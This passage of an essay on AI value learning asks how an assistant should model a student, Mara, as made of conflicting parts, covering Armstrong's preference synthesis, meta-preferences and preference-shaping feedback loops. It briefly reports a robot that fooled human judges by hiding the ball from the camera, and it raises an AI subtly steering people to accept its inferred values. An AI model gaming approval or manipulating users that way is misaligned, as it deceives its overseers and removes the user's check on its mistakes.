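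*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that describing values with a utility function neglects the possibility that some values can't be measured on one scale. This problem is more basic, because if relief from exhaustion and success in an exam are such values, even the sums for a single reading are suspect.

### Building one set of values from fragments

Perhaps an AI could combine a person's preferences without first deciding which part of her holds them. This is one attraction of Stuart Armstrong's approach. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the approach as leaving most of the work of inferring preferences to the AI. People still have to supply the right assumptions and the procedure for combining the preferences.

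Armstrong starts with partial preferences, in which a person compares two situations that differ in one respect. For example, Mara might prefer being rested to being tired. The AI then combines many such comparisons into one utility function. Someone who thinks Mara has several desires but no parts could accept all of this.

Partial preferences are hard to combine. In *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, Armstrong explains why he gave up his original method, which turned each comparison into a small utility function and added them up. Suppose Mara prefers studying to her phone, her phone to housework, and her phone to a long walk, all equally strongly. Under that method, each comparison gives half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser. Studying ends with half a point. The phone loses half a point once and gains half a point twice, so it also ends with half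 a point, even though Mara prefers studying to her phone.

If the AI then asks whether she prefers her phone to ironing, and she does, the phone now ranks first. Her preferences needn't have changed, because the AI has only asked another question.

Armstrong used a different formula in *Full toy model for preference learning*, where a robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes. Objects arrive on a conveyor belt, and the robot dislikes each step they are moved along it. But it has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one anywhere else. When no preference connects two groups of outcomes like this, the procedure gives both groups the same average value. The robot thus appears to place a positive value on some positions on the belt, which Armstrong found odd. Something similar could happen to Mara if she had compared studying to using her phone, and lying down to doing housework, but never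 studying to lying down. A default she had never heard of would then determine how much her rest counted relative to her exam.

The robot also has preferences about its own preferences. One of these, that only the bins should matter, is strong enough to cancel its weak preferences about the belt, along with their odd values. The repair works here, but it depends on the weights Armstrong gave the robot.

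Some researchers doubt that an AI learning a person's values should aim for a single utility function. One multi-agent account of the mind draws on predictive processing, the theory that brains constantly predict what they will sense. In this account, many subprograms each track something, such as hunger or social status, and push the person to act when it differs from what they predict it should be. Her behavior results from how the subprograms interact, so a utility function may describe one subprogram well but the whole person badly.

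If this account is right, an AI could align itself with several different things:

- It could do whatever Mara would approve of, which would favour whichever subprograms shape her approval.
- It could ask her, but a carefully chosen question can bring out one subprogram and not another.
- It could copy the whole process by which her subprograms settle their disputes, including the process that puts her on her phone for 60 evenings out of 200.

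Combining Mara's goals into a single coherent set is also risky, because one subprogram might eliminate its rivals. Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate on this account. A person who strongly expects to fail may act in ways that make her fail, and an AI that mistook her expectation for a wish would help her fail. This account of the mind is only a best guess, but the warning about chosen questions applies to any AI that learns by asking.

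### If choosing a split is a value judgement

A constructivist would say that the assistant's designers have been looking for a fact that doesn't exist about whether Mara's evening on the phone is a slip, a victory for one part or a rest for another. Someone has to judge what her evenings are for. A company that gives its assistant a two-system model and counts only system 2 has made that judgement for every customer.

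Even if the choice is a value judgement, some choices are worse than others. A split that predicts Mara will study when she is always on her phone is a bad guide on any view. But among the splits that predict well, somebody has to choose one, give reasons for it and answer complaints. Otherwise the choice will probably reflect the interests of whoever built the system. An assistant supplied by Mara's university might count only her planner, while one supplied by a video platform might give her thrill-seeker more weight.

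*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes value-stewardship agents, AI systems that would represent a person's values in a form that people can inspect and contest. Mara's assistant might show her that it treats phone use after a short night's sleep as rest, and let her object. This is worth doing on any of the three views. A strong realist would treat her objection as evidence, and a constructivist would see it as her taking part in a decision about her own life. But letting her object doesn't settle what the assistant should do if she objects on Monday and withdraws the objection on Tuesday.

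### Acting only where the splits agree

The assistant could restrict itself to acts that every reading supports. This would work if it were deciding whether to wake Mara in a fire. With her phone, no act scores better than another on all three readings, so the rule doesn't help the assistant choose. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because it amounts to leaving her alone, which is the worst act on two of the readings.

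Under this rule, whoever draws up the list of readings decides the outcome. If the list omits the doctor's reading, the other two both imply that the assistant should not leave Mara alone. If it omits the brother's, the remaining two both imply that nudging is better than blocking. Someone could also add a reading with reversed goals, which would fit her behaviour equally well, and the readings would then have no conclusion in common.

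Looking for more acts may help, just as a third outcome allowed every member to gain in Lee and colleagues' theory. If the assistant arranged for Mara to revise with friends on Saturday morning, the plan might score 11 for the brother, 12 for the flatmate and 14 for the doctor, and all three would prefer it to anything else on the list. The assistant may not find such a plan, but searching for one is probably more useful than searching for the perfect compromise between blocking and nudging.

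Avoiding disagreement is hardest when the future is unlike the past. A commenter on Steiner's post objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if AI systems are inventing new technologies. Mara's friends know what she is like with a phone, but they don't know what she would want from a device that could remove tiredness. Their readings of her might differ on whether she should use it, refuse it or put off the decision.

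### Letting Mara choose the split

Letting Mara decide seems natural because the assistant is supposed to serve her, but how much her choice settles depends on which view is right. For a strong realist, her choice is only evidence of which subagents she has, because choosing the brother's reading won't make her any less tired. On the pattern view, she can choose among the splits that predict her well, much as Jones and Brown could each choose a pattern, but choosing a split that predicts her badly doesn't make it right. A constructivist has the most reason to accept her choice, since she has a better claim than a company to say what her evenings are for.

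But the designers still have to decide when to ask her, and they can't choose a time without relying on some view of how she is divided. Suppose Mara reads descriptions of the three splits on Sunday morning and chooses the flatmate's. At ten on Tuesday night, she tells the assistant that there is no thrill-seeker and she is just exhausted. Giving priority to her Sunday answer favours the rested self, while following her latest instruction favours whichever self is awake at night. Even a rule that delays any change until the next morning favours the rested self, who then makes the final decision.

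Mara's explanation of herself may also come from only some of what motivates her. If people learn to describe themselves in ways that others accept, an assistant that relies on her description may learn her friends' standards and miss what she cares about. Something similar could happen even if she were sincere, as the split-brain patient was when explaining the shovel.

An assistant that aims for Mara's approval could also win it by presenting a reading well. *Goodhart* recalls a similar problem in an experiment where people trained a robot to pick up a ball by judging what it did. The robot fooled them by just putting its hand between the camera and the ball. Mara's choice is better protected if she can see how each reading would have handled particular evenings last month, and if she can change her mind later, but whoever chooses which evenings to show her could still influence her choice.

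### What Mara wants to want

People also have preferences about their own preferences. Mara might wish she cared less about her phone, or want nobody to treat her tiredness as a character flaw. Armstrong and Steiner both give such meta-preferences an important role. For Steiner, they include how a person wants others to model her, so they are directly relevant to choosing a split.

An AI could gather a person's meta-preferences from what she says and does over a long time. This has an advantage over asking her once to pick a split, because her meta-preferences might support different splits for different purposes. She might want the assistant to see a planner and a thrill-seeker when it arranges her week, and a tired person when it speaks to her at night.

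Even when a person's meta-preference is clear, the assistant still needs to know how much to change a subagent's weight. Suppose Mara wants her thrill-seeker to count for less. On the flatmate's reading, blocking the phone scores 10 and nudging scores 11, with 6 from the planner and 5 from the thrill-seeker. If the thrill-seeker's weight falls by 10 per cent, nudging scores 10.5 and is still better. If it falls by 30 per cent, nudging scores 9.5 and the assistant should block the phone. Mara said "less" and probably had no percentage in mind, so the designers or the AI will have to choose one.

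A conflict between parts can also reappear among their meta-preferences. The planner may want the thrill-seeker to be quieter, while the thrill-seeker wants the planner to stop making her feel guilty. If the assistant counted only the planner's wish as Mara's own, it would be assuming that the planner is the real Mara. It could look for her preferences about those preferences, but few people have definite ones, and what they say about such abstract matters can be a poor guide to action. Someone may say she wants all her values to be simple and consistent without realising which of them she would lose.

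Steiner accepts that the method is circular, since the AI uses inferred preferences to decide how to infer preferences. This doesn't necessarily make the method unworkable, because people also revise their views of themselves this way. But the result may depend on where the AI starts. If it first sees Mara as one agent who slips, it may treat her complaints about guilt as excuses, whereas if it first sees a tired self, it may treat them as reasonable objections. The unsolved problems listed in *Goodhart* include how to find out a person's higher-order preferences and how to use them to change the way an AI learns.

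### An assistant that creates the part it serves

The example so far has assumed that Mara stays the same while the assistant studies her. But an assistant that keeps asking what her thrill-seeker wants could set off the looping effect that Hacking described. If the flatmate's split then predicted her evenings best, the assistant would count this as a success and serve the thrill-seeker with more confidence, even though its own questions had helped to create that subagent.

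*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models a related effect, in which a recommender identifies users by a few attributes and its recommendations influence what they come to prefer. A third user's long-term preferences ended up identical to the first user's when those two had close attributes, and like the second user's when the third user's attributes were close to the second's instead. This result comes from a mathematical model, not an experiment on people, but it suggests that Mara's preferences might come to match those of other thrill-seekers if her assistant classed her with them and treated them all alike.

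A strong realist would object that the assistant has altered what it was trying to measure. On the pattern view, the thrill-seeker may now be real and the assistant's description of her accurate, but that doesn't show that creating her was good for Mara. A constructivist would ask who authorised the assistant to make such a change. Mara is now satisfied with how the assistant treats her thrill-seeker, but that wouldn't reassure a defender of any of these views.

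It would be worse if the AI did this deliberately. People may reject any account of their values from a machine, and one suggestion is that a safe AI might subtly steer them towards accepting the values it has inferred. That would remove the best check on its mistakes, since Mara's refusal to recognise herself in its description may mean that the description is wrong. *Full-Stack Alignment* treats as an open question how to tell whether an AI is giving someone moral help or subtly manipulating her.

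Designers could at least test whether an assistant's questions shape people by accident. They could recruit several hundred volunteers and have the assistant ask each of them, at random, about a thrill-seeker, about tiredness or about neither. If the people asked about a thrill-seeker later behaved more like the flatmate's description, and those asked about tiredness more like the doctor's, the questions would be partly responsible for the difference. Comparing both groups with the people asked about neither would show how large the effect was. The designers would still have to decide which questions an assistant should ask, and a person who has never thought of herself as having parts may prefer that it didn't raise the subject.
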